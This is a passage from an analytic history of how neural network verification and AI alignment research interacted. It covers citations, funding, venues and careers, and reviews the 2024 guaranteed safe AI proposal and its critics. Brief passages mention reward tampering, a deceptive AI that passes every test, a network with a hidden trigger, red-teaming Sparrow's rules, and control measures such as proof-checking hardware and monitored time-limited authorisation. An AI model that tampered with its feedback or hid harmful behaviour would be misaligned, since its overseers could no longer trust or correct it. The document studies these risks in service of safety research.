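The October 2020 version of the verification survey by Liu and colleagues lists 77 references. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda covering robustness, monitoring, alignment and the wider setting in which people use AI, lists 213. The two lists share only one entry, the certified defence paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on both subjects, also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

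The survey by Liu and colleagues cites no alignment agenda. This is weak evidence that the two fields were separate, because the survey is a technical comparison of algorithms. It omits even methods for training networks to satisfy a property, so a discussion of human values would be unexpected.

The agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues is a better test because its scope is wide. Its 213 references include a study of cigarette advertising and the moral sayings of a Roman slave, but not Reluplex or any other complete verifier. Only four are about guarantees for a network's behaviour. Three of these are cited for a single sentence suggesting that researchers improve robustness certificates, and the fourth is about certified detection of unfamiliar inputs. Two of the three describe methods that add random noise to the input and derive a guarantee from how the network's answers vary, rather than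 reasoning through the network's layers as a verifier does.

Hendrycks and colleagues may have left out the verification researchers on purpose. They thought research on adversarial robustness focused too heavily on attackers who can change an input only slightly. They pointed out that malware doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program, because the attack succeeds as long as the detector misses it. Small changes were the verification community's most common test case, so Hendrycks and colleagues had a reason to pass over much of its work.

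Other alignment researchers did cite verification research. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues praised the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance, and in 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger cited Reluplex and several related papers. Two reference lists can't establish how often one field cites another, and many pairs of specialities in machine learning probably cite each other no more often. But the lists show that a researcher could write a broad and well-informed agenda for machine learning safety in 2021 while hardly mentioning neural network verification.

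### Verification in the Alignment Newsletter

Citations would also not show what people read. Many alignment researchers followed the field through the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Rohin Shah founded in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley and continued after moving to DeepMind. It had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. Shah and a few others summarised new papers, gave their opinions, and kept all the summaries in a public spreadsheet with a category for verification. In a 2021 piece on careers in formal verification, Quinn Dougherty offered that category as the reading list on attempts to bring verification and AI together, warning that it was not exhaustive.

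One issue, from around the end of 2020, covered four verification papers. The main one, by Greg Anderson and colleagues, was about an agent that has to learn by trial and error without ever doing anything unsafe. Their method needs a model of the worst that the environment can do, and works roughly like this:

1. The researchers write a simple policy by hand and prove that it never leaves a certain set of safe states.
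2. They train a neural network to imitate that policy.
3. The agent follows the network whenever its chosen action is certain to keep the agent within the safe set. Otherwise it follows the simple policy.
4. Training improves the network. The researchers then convert the improved agent back into a simple policy, prove a new safe set for it and start again.

Earlier methods tried to find safe actions for every possible state. This method considers only the states the current policy might reach, so the proofs are easier and the restrictions on the agent can be looser. Shah liked that and had the background to judge it, having worked on programming languages before turning to alignment.

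Shah thought the real challenge for verification in alignment was to handle "fuzzy specifications", and saw a way to start on it. Since the safe set in this method changes over time, people could use their feedback to extend it, like a growing list of permitted states, without having to define safety completely at the outset. This is similar to Paul Christiano's idea of building up trust in stages, but Shah had a working algorithm to apply it to.

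The issue also reported a faster way to compute semidefinite bounds, the tight but computationally demanding kind that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had used. For one handwritten-digit classifier, the method could certify 87.8 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 0.4 per cent for linear methods, which need less computation.

So at least some alignment researchers received accurate summaries of current verification research by email, which makes it harder to blame the separation on ignorance. This does not show that many subscribers read the summaries, let alone that anyone used the methods.

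### The "Alignment Gaps" exchange

*Alignment Gaps*, a 2024 forum post, accused alignment researchers of missing this literature, saying that alignment preprints often fail to mention peer-reviewed formal research that bears directly on their subject. The author, who worked at the telecommunications company Ericsson, had quickly surveyed four alignment topics and the academic work closest to them. The author admitted to a bias towards formal methods, especially the formal study of argument, and to knowing less about machine learning.

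The first topic was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms that a trained network has learned. The author saw this as close to formal verification and to a related field that produces explanations with guarantees. Such an explanation might be a rule that the network always gives a certain answer when a few inputs lie within given ranges, with every condition necessary for the guarantee. The author suggested that interpretability researchers translate the circuits they find into a formal language and study the logical relations between them.

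A second example was AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which gave the more useful information. The original preprint does not mention about two decades of research on formal rules for debates between software agents. Other researchers later used tools from that research to formalise the proposal. The author did not think every alignment paper had this fault, and praised a preprint on cooperation between AI systems for covering the related work well.

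A reader who enjoyed the post objected that it sometimes sounded like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite one on mice. Psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, but they don't need to discuss it in every paper. Similarly, a paper on deep networks doesn't need to discuss how to interpret decision trees.

The author replied that general relevance was not enough to require a citation. Researchers should search briefly for closely related work, and if they find any, they have three options:

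- They can mention it, so that someone else can follow it up.
- They can argue that it doesn't apply to their problem.
- They can use it, or show a specific problem that it fails to solve.

The author accepted that interpretability researchers might take the second option with formal verification. One of the main interpretability papers had already dismissed an older style of explanation research in this way, and the author thought that dismissal was right.

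I think the author makes the stronger case in this exchange on verification, though the reader is right about decision trees. Verification and mechanistic interpretability study the same trained networks, so they are closer to each other than people and mice are. But the second option would often be easy to defend. A proof that an output stays within a range doesn't show what a circuit does, as Armando Tacchella had told MIRI ten years earlier.

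The author also called it "absurd" that developers spend so much on training models and so little on verifying them. Citing a personal communication, the author reported that tools can verify networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds. The verifier competition included a network of about that size, but the verification covered only small changes to a picture, which is far from what an alignment researcher would want to prove about a language model.

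The post is an informed complaint, but it is limited as evidence because it counts no papers, and an expert in almost any field can find newcomers who have overlooked it. Another reader suspected that AI safety researchers isolate themselves from academia, perhaps deliberately, and that academics distrust them in return. That was only an impression, but the two communities did publish in different places.

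### Where each community published

A verification researcher with a better algorithm can show the improvement in a table. Liu and colleagues, for example, wrote simplified versions of many verifiers and ran them on a property of one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a 24-hour limit. They fixed three of the five inputs to make the problem easier. Their version of Reluplex proved the property in about 49 minutes. At least six other methods ran out of time, while Wong and Kolter's incomplete method took less than a thousandth of a second.

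Results like these suit conferences because reviewers can immediately see what is new. From 2020 the annual competition compared tools on shared benchmarks, and from 2021 it also scored and ranked them. A doctoral student could build a career on solving more of those benchmarks. The specification is given in the competition, so working out what an office robot should do would have earned no points.

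Alignment research had no such scoreboard, and much of it never went to a conference. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. In the collection by Kirchner and colleagues, forum posts outnumber preprints three to one. Researchers could publish a post within days and get comments from the people who cared most about the subject. They could also make arguments about what would happen to a system much more capable than any that existed, and reviewers at a formal methods conference would have had trouble assessing those arguments.

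Citation counts miss some of the contact between the two fields. Christiano's 2018 essay on worst-case guarantees discusses Reluplex and a certified defence, but standard citation indexes would not count it because it is a blog post. Verification researchers also had little reason to look for forum posts, which brought them no credit in their own field and would not have appeared in a search of conference proceedings.

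Verification researchers also published at machine learning conferences. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites 15 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, and only 12 from conferences on formal methods and programming languages. Six of those 12 are from Computer-Aided Verification, where Reluplex appeared. Alignment researchers who worked in machine learning went to the same three machine learning conferences, so they could have met verification researchers there. The gap was wider between conference research in both fields and the forums.

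Even in shared venues, alignment researchers did not always explain why they cared. Hendrycks later wrote that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He and a co-author published a second version, framed around existential risk, on a forum. The academic version cites no Alignment Forum posts. This was a sensible way to reach machine learning researchers, but a verification researcher could read the paper without learning what worried many of its likely readers most.

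### Who paid for the research

Verification researchers got most of their funding from governments and from companies that had products to certify. The Federal Aviation Administration and the chipmaker Intel helped fund Reluplex. Its successor, Marabou, had support from DARPA, the Israel Science Foundation and several companies. Liu and colleagues thank Stanford's automotive research centre. These funders already had requirements to meet for aircraft, chips or cars, so they did not need outer alignment to be solved first.

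After the 2015 grant round, Open Philanthropy was the main funder of alignment research. Most of its grants were unrelated to proof, but a few at Stanford went to people who worked on verification or close to it.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | May 2017 | $1,337,600 over four years | AI safety and alignment research |
| Dorsa Sadigh | January 2020 | $6,500 | Travel costs for speakers at a seminar on AI safety |
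| Percy Liang | 2021 | $1,500,000 over three years | AI safety and alignment research |
| Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri | July 2022 | $153,820 | Alignment research |

The first grant was far larger than a typical project in the 2015 round. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), the grant would cover about a fifth of Liang's research time and three graduate students. Liang planned to choose from four topics: robustness against adversarial attacks, verifying the implementation of machine learning systems (proving that the code does what its designers intended), systems that recognise when they don't know something, and ways to give a system its goals in ordinary language.

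Two technical advisers reviewed Liang's proposal and recommended the grant, but they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about how useful some parts of it would be. Open Philanthropy decided to leave the agenda open and debate it over time. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had been sceptical of another line of research until Liang persuaded him. So the largest alignment funder was willing to pay for robustness and verification when it trusted the person doing the work, even if it was unsure about the topic. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021, saying that it hoped to speed up technical progress and bring younger researchers into alignment.

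Some of the money reached certified robustness almost at once. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute in their 2018 paper. They also thanked Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*, and Wong and Kolter for experimental results to compare with their own. Alignment funders had therefore helped pay for a paper that verification researchers would recognise as part of their field, and its authors were in touch with people who built verifiers. Open Philanthropy also gave Raghunathan one of its first fellowships for doctoral students in AI.

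In 2021 Open Philanthropy funded several more university laboratories that studied adversarial robustness, including those of Aleksander Madry at MIT, Matthias Hein at Tübingen and Raghunathan, who was joining Carnegie Mellon. Hein had worked on certificates as well as attacks, and co-wrote the paper on the certified detector that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Most research on adversarial robustness is experimental, so not all of this money counts as funding for verification.

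The two remaining grants in the table were small and went to people from formal methods. Sadigh had written *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* with Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* (2020) records a gift for visiting speakers' travel. The 2022 grant to Barrett and Viteri, a Stanford student, is the clearest case of an alignment funder paying a builder of neural network verifiers, since Barrett co-wrote both *Reluplex* and the survey by Liu and colleagues. Open Philanthropy described their project only as research on AI alignment, so the money may not have paid for any proofs. The 2022 grant was about a twentieth of what Liang's group received in its two grants.

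These records fit quite well with the claim that alignment funders paid for certified robustness through people they already knew from machine learning, and gave very little to researchers from formal methods until the middle of 2022. The records disprove the stronger claim that these funders ignored verification.

### People who moved

DeepMind employed both kinds of researcher. In March 2019 its robust and verified AI group, whose members included Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal, published an essay about three ways to make a learned system meet its specification. Researchers can search for violations, train the system to avoid them, or prove that there are none. The group also described, in terms of specifications, the problem that alignment researchers call outer alignment. It wrote that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and that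 more intelligent agents would have to learn parts of their specifications from human feedback.

Kohli was prominent in both literatures. Liu and colleagues cite four verification papers that he co-wrote, and Kirchner and colleagues list Steinhardt and a P. Kohli, presumably the same person, among the top authors in one of their alignment clusters. The group also produced one of the few papers that brought the two sets of researchers together. Dvijotham, Uesato and Kohli wrote it with Raghunathan, Steinhardt, Liang and others, and it described the faster semidefinite method that Shah's newsletter reported.

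Members of the group then went different ways:

- Uesato began to work with DeepMind's alignment researchers. In 2020 they published a study of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that supplies its feedback, and an essay on the boat that went in circles.
- Uesato, Po-Sen Huang and Sumanth Dathathri, who had all worked on verified networks, were among the authors of a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback.
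- Dvijotham continued to work on certified robustness, and published a paper on it in 2022 with Zico Kolter and Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.
- Kohli turned to scientific applications of AI and led the part of DeepMind that produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Former verification researchers could bring only some of their methods to Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. DeepMind gave it 23 rules in plain English, such as not to make threatening statements, and asked people to trick it into breaking them. They succeeded in 8 per cent of their attempts. Rules and a deliberate search for violations would have been familiar from the 2019 essay. But nobody could write "threatening" as a condition on a network's output, so the third method, proof, could not be used.

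Ramana Kumar, the 2015 grant winner who had worked on verified compilers, made a similar move from a more distant field. He joined DeepMind's alignment researchers and co-wrote both the tampering study and the essay about the boat with Uesato. Shah had moved from programming languages to alignment as a student. People who made this move knew formal methods, but their alignment research was mostly about rewards, incentives and human feedback.

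Steinhardt's career followed the same direction within machine learning. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019, a year after the certified defence appeared. The reference list of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives a rough picture of his later work. He is an author of ten of its 213 entries, and of those ten only the certified defence is about proofs. Most of the later ones test models on unusual inputs, knowledge or moral judgement. Hendrycks, then his student, is an author of most of them.

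Career advice in the alignment community also steered people away from formal verification. Dougherty (2024), in *July 2024 welcome edition*, recalled spending a few years telling people that formal verification was not what they were looking for. This was mainly a response to people who thought one could simply capture alignment in a specification. A student who was good at proofs and wanted to reduce the risk from advanced AI would have heard that advice from people who knew the subject.

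The founders of Stanford's Center for AI Safety stayed in verification and widened its scope. Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, who both co-wrote *Reluplex*, directed the centre, and Sadigh was among its faculty. (It has no connection with the San Francisco nonprofit of the same name, which Hendrycks co-founded in 2022.) The centre's researchers worked on formal methods, control and transparency, with aircraft and cars as typical applications. Despite the centre's name, someone who learned about AI safety from the Alignment Forum could easily have missed it. Open Philanthropy did pay in 2020 for some outside experts on AI safety to travel to Stanford as speakers.

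## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and its critics, 2022–2024

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, and Sanjit Seshia, who had been asking since 2016 what formal methods would need to deal with AI. They also include Stuart Russell, Steve Omohundro and several people who worked mainly on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Such joint papers had been rare, so this one is strong evidence against the claim that the two communities kept apart. However, it is better evidence of contact with formal methods in general than with neural network verification, because the proposal mostly doesn't rely on proofs about networks.

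### The Open Agency Architecture

The guaranteed safe AI proposal developed on the alignment community's forums. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, asked in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* how to build an AI system that ends the period of acute risk from AI without creating worse risks.

His answer was to split the work into parts that people can check separately. One part learns a model of the world from scientific data and collects people's preferences about outcomes. A second plans using that model, and a third acts in real time. The 2024 paper credits Eric Drexler with an earlier version of this division of labour. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler compares AI systems with organisations that build factories or develop drugs, where it would be a mistake to merge planning, decision-making, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process".

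Dalrymple's plan rested on four hypotheses:

- *Scientific sufficiency.* AI can help to build a predictive model that is accurate enough for the job and that people understand as well as they understand existing science.
- *Deontic sufficiency.* People can list some measurable features of the future such that keeping all of them near zero makes it very likely that humanity survives.
- *Model-checking feasibility.* A formally verified checker can put reliable bounds on how a trained system will perform in the model, and researchers can build one soon enough to matter.
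- *Time-bounded optimisation.* Developers can limit how far ahead the system plans, so that it doesn't lock in one future for good.

He found all four plausible. He thought that if one were false, people would notice before they deployed anything, so the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

For the third hypothesis, Dalrymple borrowed directly from verification. The proposed checker would split a problem into cases and bound each case, as complete neural network verifiers do. AI would suggest how to split, and bad suggestions would slow the checker without making it wrong. Swisa and Katz later did much the same for network verifiers.

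His treatment of uncertainty also resembles interval arithmetic. An ordinary probabilistic model gives each event a single probability, but Dalrymple's would hold a set of probability distributions wherever nobody can justify a single number, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a robot's sensor misses one person in a hundred, and nobody knows how likely people are to step into the robot's path. The model would include every probability from 0 to 1. In the worst case someone always steps out, and the robot fails to see them 1 per cent of the time. If that risk is acceptable, the robot is safe enough however often people step out.

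One reader restated the plan using the deliberately odd task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, without having any other large effect on the world. People would make a huge effort to build a model they understood at every level, from quantum chemistry up to plates. They would then look for a policy they could prove would do the task with fairly high probability in every version of the model. A policy with a hidden harmful plan should fail in at least one version, so no such proof would exist for it.

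The reader, who was explaining the plan rather than defending it, pointed out two difficulties: finding such a policy is much the same task as building and aligning a general AI, and whatever finds it may exploit any gap in the theorem. The reader also told Dalrymple that if the idea worked, there should be a much smaller example of it working, and Dalrymple apparently agreed.

### "Provably safe systems"

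Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro used proof differently in *Provably safe systems* (September 2023). Their approach relied on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks proofs in almost any area of mathematics is only 300 lines long. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the AI doesn't write the checker.

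Tegmark and Omohundro built on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A proof-carrying program comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that runs only such programs, and secure chips in dangerous equipment that check for compliance before each action. If terrorists tried to design and release a virus, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety.

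They called this the only path to controllable general AI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so, they argued, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. This holds if the axioms describe the machine completely, though the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. If the axioms leave out facts about the machine's surroundings that keep it safe, a safe machine may have no proof of its safety.

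Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that the finished systems would generally not be neural networks, a view they called controversial. They thought the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify. Neural networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights a little at a time, but this advantage stops mattering after training. An AI could then rewrite what the network has learned as ordinary code, with a proof attached.

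This would leave neural network verifiers with little to do, because networks would help to discover algorithms and proofs, and nobody would need to prove anything about the networks themselves. The weak point is the step of rewriting learned knowledge as code. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that an AI might need to reach human level before it could do this for all of its own knowledge, which may be too late. They hoped that a second AI could do it sooner by studying the first one's network.

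They had more reason for confidence about the proofs. AI systems had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in one large library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that success rates for automatically verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. AI succeeded in writing verified code in 82 per cent of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

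### How the 17 authors came together

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio realised there how similar their research plans were, and later called this a key cause of their joint paper. None of the four had made a career in formal methods, so the initiative seems to have come from the people worried about AI risk, as it had in 2013.

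Formal methods researchers had been moving in the same direction. The paper names seven lines of work as central examples of guaranteed safe AI, including one from Seshia and one from Jeannette Wing, another formal methods researcher. The two fields already had a link at Oxford through Joar Skalse, who drafted the paper with Dalrymple. Skalse had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Hubinger, and had since published on reward functions with Alessandro Abate, who works on verification and control.

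Grouped by the work they are best known for, the authors look like this:

| Main background | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk and alignment | Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber, Omohundro, Russell, Skalse, Tegmark | 7 |
| Formal methods | Abate, Barrett, Seshia, Wing | 4 |
| Machine learning and robotics | Bengio, Szegedy, Zhao | 3 |
| Cognitive science and probabilistic programming | Tan, Tenenbaum | 2 |
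| Logic and causality | Halpern | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Joseph Halpern's research on the logic of knowledge is close enough to formal methods that one could count him as a fifth person in that group.

Only Barrett clearly works on neural network verification in the narrow sense of building tools that prove properties of trained networks. A looser definition would also include Seshia, who mostly verifies larger systems that contain networks, and Abate, who has used networks to help construct proofs. Barrett, Abate and Wing were contributing authors, while Seshia was one of six "core" authors, who ranked just below the two who drafted the paper.

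The text covers the verification of neural networks and other AI systems in only one paragraph, which describes no particular algorithm and cites Albarghouthi's textbook and an article by Seshia and colleagues for further reading.

### The 2024 framework

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

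- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes how well the AI satisfies the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Under the definition, the specification should also reflect risk limits that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where possible it should err toward overstating what could happen.

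An appendix puts this more formally. A policy π looks at everything the AI has observed and done so far and gives the probabilities of its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, which could be the highest probability of harm that the model allows. The verifier V computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if

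V(π, m) lies in a permitted range, such as 0 to 0.0001.

For each component, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The columns below use separate scales, so Level 4 in one doesn't correspond to Level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
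| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
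| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical rules that use trained networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written rules that people have audited part by part | Automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
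| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. The broader definition also allows an estimate that approaches a true upper limit with more computation. This guarantee is much weaker, because the estimate may still be far too low when somebody has to act on it.

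Engineers can write a good world model by hand when they control the setting, as they do for some aircraft controllers. For economies, ecosystems or ordinary users, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do most of the modelling, for example by having language models write the world model as a readable program. They doubted that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Instead, they suggested listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The verifier may then reject a system because of behaviour that no real person would show, a problem Seshia had warned about with models of other drivers.

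The specification may be harder still. One appendix defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Suppose patients with a certain disease normally end up with a health score of 0.6 out of 1. An AI recommends drug A, and the patient ends up at 0.3, whereas drug B would have led to 0.8, so the recommendation caused harm. The definition is exact, but somebody has to supply the scale, the default of 0.6 and a model that can predict what drug B would have done. The paper says that doing this in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

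A chatbot that must never give harmful advice shows how the two problems combine. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

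The paper's eight possible applications vary enormously in difficulty. The first is translating a program from the programming language C to Rust. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model only has to describe the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Researchers have already solved simple cases of this problem. The last application is an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, whose world model has to predict how the climate will respond to each intervention.

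### From proofs about a network to proofs about its actions

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't cover what happens after somebody acts on them. With a world model, researchers can state requirements about those outcomes without having to interpret the network. Dalrymple and colleagues require only that the verifier and world model establish that the AI, or a particular output, is safe, "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

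The small network with a hidden trigger was supposed to keep its output y at or below 1. If a simple program between the network and the world blocks any output above 1, the trigger is harmless, and nobody has to find it or analyse the network. A system like this can check each proposed action as it comes up, so it doesn't have to deal with every possible prompt in advance. Because the check applies to what the system actually does, it also offers a way around the argument that a deceptive system could pass every test.

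Checking y ≤ 1 is easy because only the number itself matters. If the output is a molecule, a business plan or a piece of advice, the checker has to work out its consequences, so most of the difficulty moves to the world model. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of alignment research, notes that the approach avoids having to extract hidden knowledge from a network but requires people to "solve ontology", which roughly means settling what kinds of things the world model should describe.

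Dalrymple and colleagues argued that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI system itself. They gave the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They said the same may be true in other domains, but that only experience will tell. Chess may be an unusually favorable example, because people invented its rules and wrote them down, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for an economy.

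### How much a fallible world model weakens the guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 0.0001 if the world model is right, and suppose there is a 0.05 chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof says nothing about that case, so harm might then be certain. The overall bound is

P(harm) ≤ 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.050095.

The bound on the probability of harm has risen from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 20. Improving the verifier would hardly lower it, since even a proof that harm is impossible within the model would leave it at 1 in 20. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to about 1 in 40. Once the proof is reasonably good, nearly all the remaining effort should go into improving the model.

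The calculation assumes the worst whenever the model is wrong. Many errors would do no damage, so the result doesn't mean that one such system in 20 would cause harm. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in 100, the overall probability would be at most 0.0006. But using that lower figure would require evidence about how the system behaves where the model fails, which the proof can't provide. One time in 100 could also be far too optimistic for a system with a bad goal, because such a system might look for the model's mistakes, as Omohundro warned in 2013. The 0.05 is itself made up, since nobody has an established way to estimate how likely a model of the world is to be wrong.

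Dalrymple and colleagues included a similar calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the chance of failure at each step is ε = 0.001, the chance of no failure is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggested authorising a system for a limited time, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless somebody had verified it again. They also suggested monitoring whether the model's predictions match what happens, with a simple, trustworthy backup to take over if they don't. Gerwin Klein had recommended a verified backup for autonomous vehicles when MIRI interviewed him a decade earlier.

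### Hatfield-Dodds: the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the 2024 paper, maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users that searches for inputs on which a program breaks a stated property. In an October talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed too much for it.

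His first objection was that nobody can reason formally about a large model's weights. Even a model with a few billion weights is far too big for verification tools to handle usefully. Researchers can simplify the task by ignoring the rounding in a computer's arithmetic, but then their conclusions may not apply to the real system. Szász and colleagues showed that verifiers can be fooled, which supports his point about rounding.

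This objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to scale up tools like Reluplex, but it mostly doesn't apply to the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro agreed that networks are too messy to verify, which is why they wanted to replace them with code. The 2024 framework lets people check a network's outputs instead of the network itself. The objection still applies if developers want an advance guarantee covering everything a network might do, since they would then have to reason about its whole policy.

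Hatfield-Dodds's second objection was that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why. He thought the worst example was the DNA synthesis machine that requires a proof of safety. Biologists don't even know what all of human DNA does, so he thought the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

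The 2024 paper had anticipated the general point. It argues that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It also argues that if nobody can model the world well enough to prove a system safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. The first argument is right, and explicit assumptions are easier for outsiders to challenge. The second is weaker, because people rely on many things they can't model precisely, such as drugs that pass clinical trials. Hatfield-Dodds's preferred method would also produce a list of explicit assumptions, with much less work.

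His third objection was to the hope that verified software could replace capable AI. He welcomed AI that writes verified programs, but expected machine learning to remain better at the things it does best, so people would still have to deal with its risks. He also thought that limiting an AI to answering questions is an unstable safety measure, because anybody can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot. Tegmark's later results show that AI can write verified code for a growing range of tasks. They weaken only the claim that machine learning will remain better, and only for tasks where somebody can state exactly what the code should do.

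Supporters and critics of the proposal both said they wanted formal verification to be one of several methods, so they disagreed mainly about how much of AI safety it could ever cover.

### Dickson: physics, biology and missing data

Andrew Dickson had published a longer critique that August, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that engineers have no complete set of rules for the physical world. For example, before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally checked some of its software for internal errors. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

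Dickson also argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect rules, the simulation would need detailed measurements of the body's starting condition, which nobody can obtain.

Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete account of the fundamental laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have formal models of their fields. This answer is weak for biology. The 2024 paper itself points out that we can't determine from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

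Omohundro's other replies were better. He wanted engineers to design systems so that their safety is provable, which is much easier than proving things about whatever happens to exist. He was mainly interested in protecting infrastructure, for example by showing that a given class of attackers can't extract a secret key. He also pointed out that a proof about the future doesn't always require a simulation. Take a weight on a frictionless spring. Its total energy

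E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 2 and we know only that E is at most 4, the weight will never move more than 2 units from its resting point. This holds forever, and nobody had to measure exactly where the weight started.

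The spring example is a good answer to the claim that every guarantee needs complete data about the starting condition, but it works because physicists know a simple quantity that limits the spring's motion. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity for a human body, a market or a conversation.

On DNA, the two sides were partly arguing about different proposals. The 2024 paper gives, as an example of something achievable, a machine that provably refuses to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which doesn't require a simulation of the human body. But it also describes a hypothetical AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted design software to reject anything not "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection is convincing against these broader versions. Checking sequences against a list is feasible, but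 it offers no protection against a pathogen nobody has thought of.

Dickson also thought the proponents were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair to the 2024 paper, which allows a specification to include probabilities of harm. The reply is correct, but readers could easily have got that impression from *Provably safe systems*, which aimed to make harm physically impossible.

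### A model can be cautious without being exact

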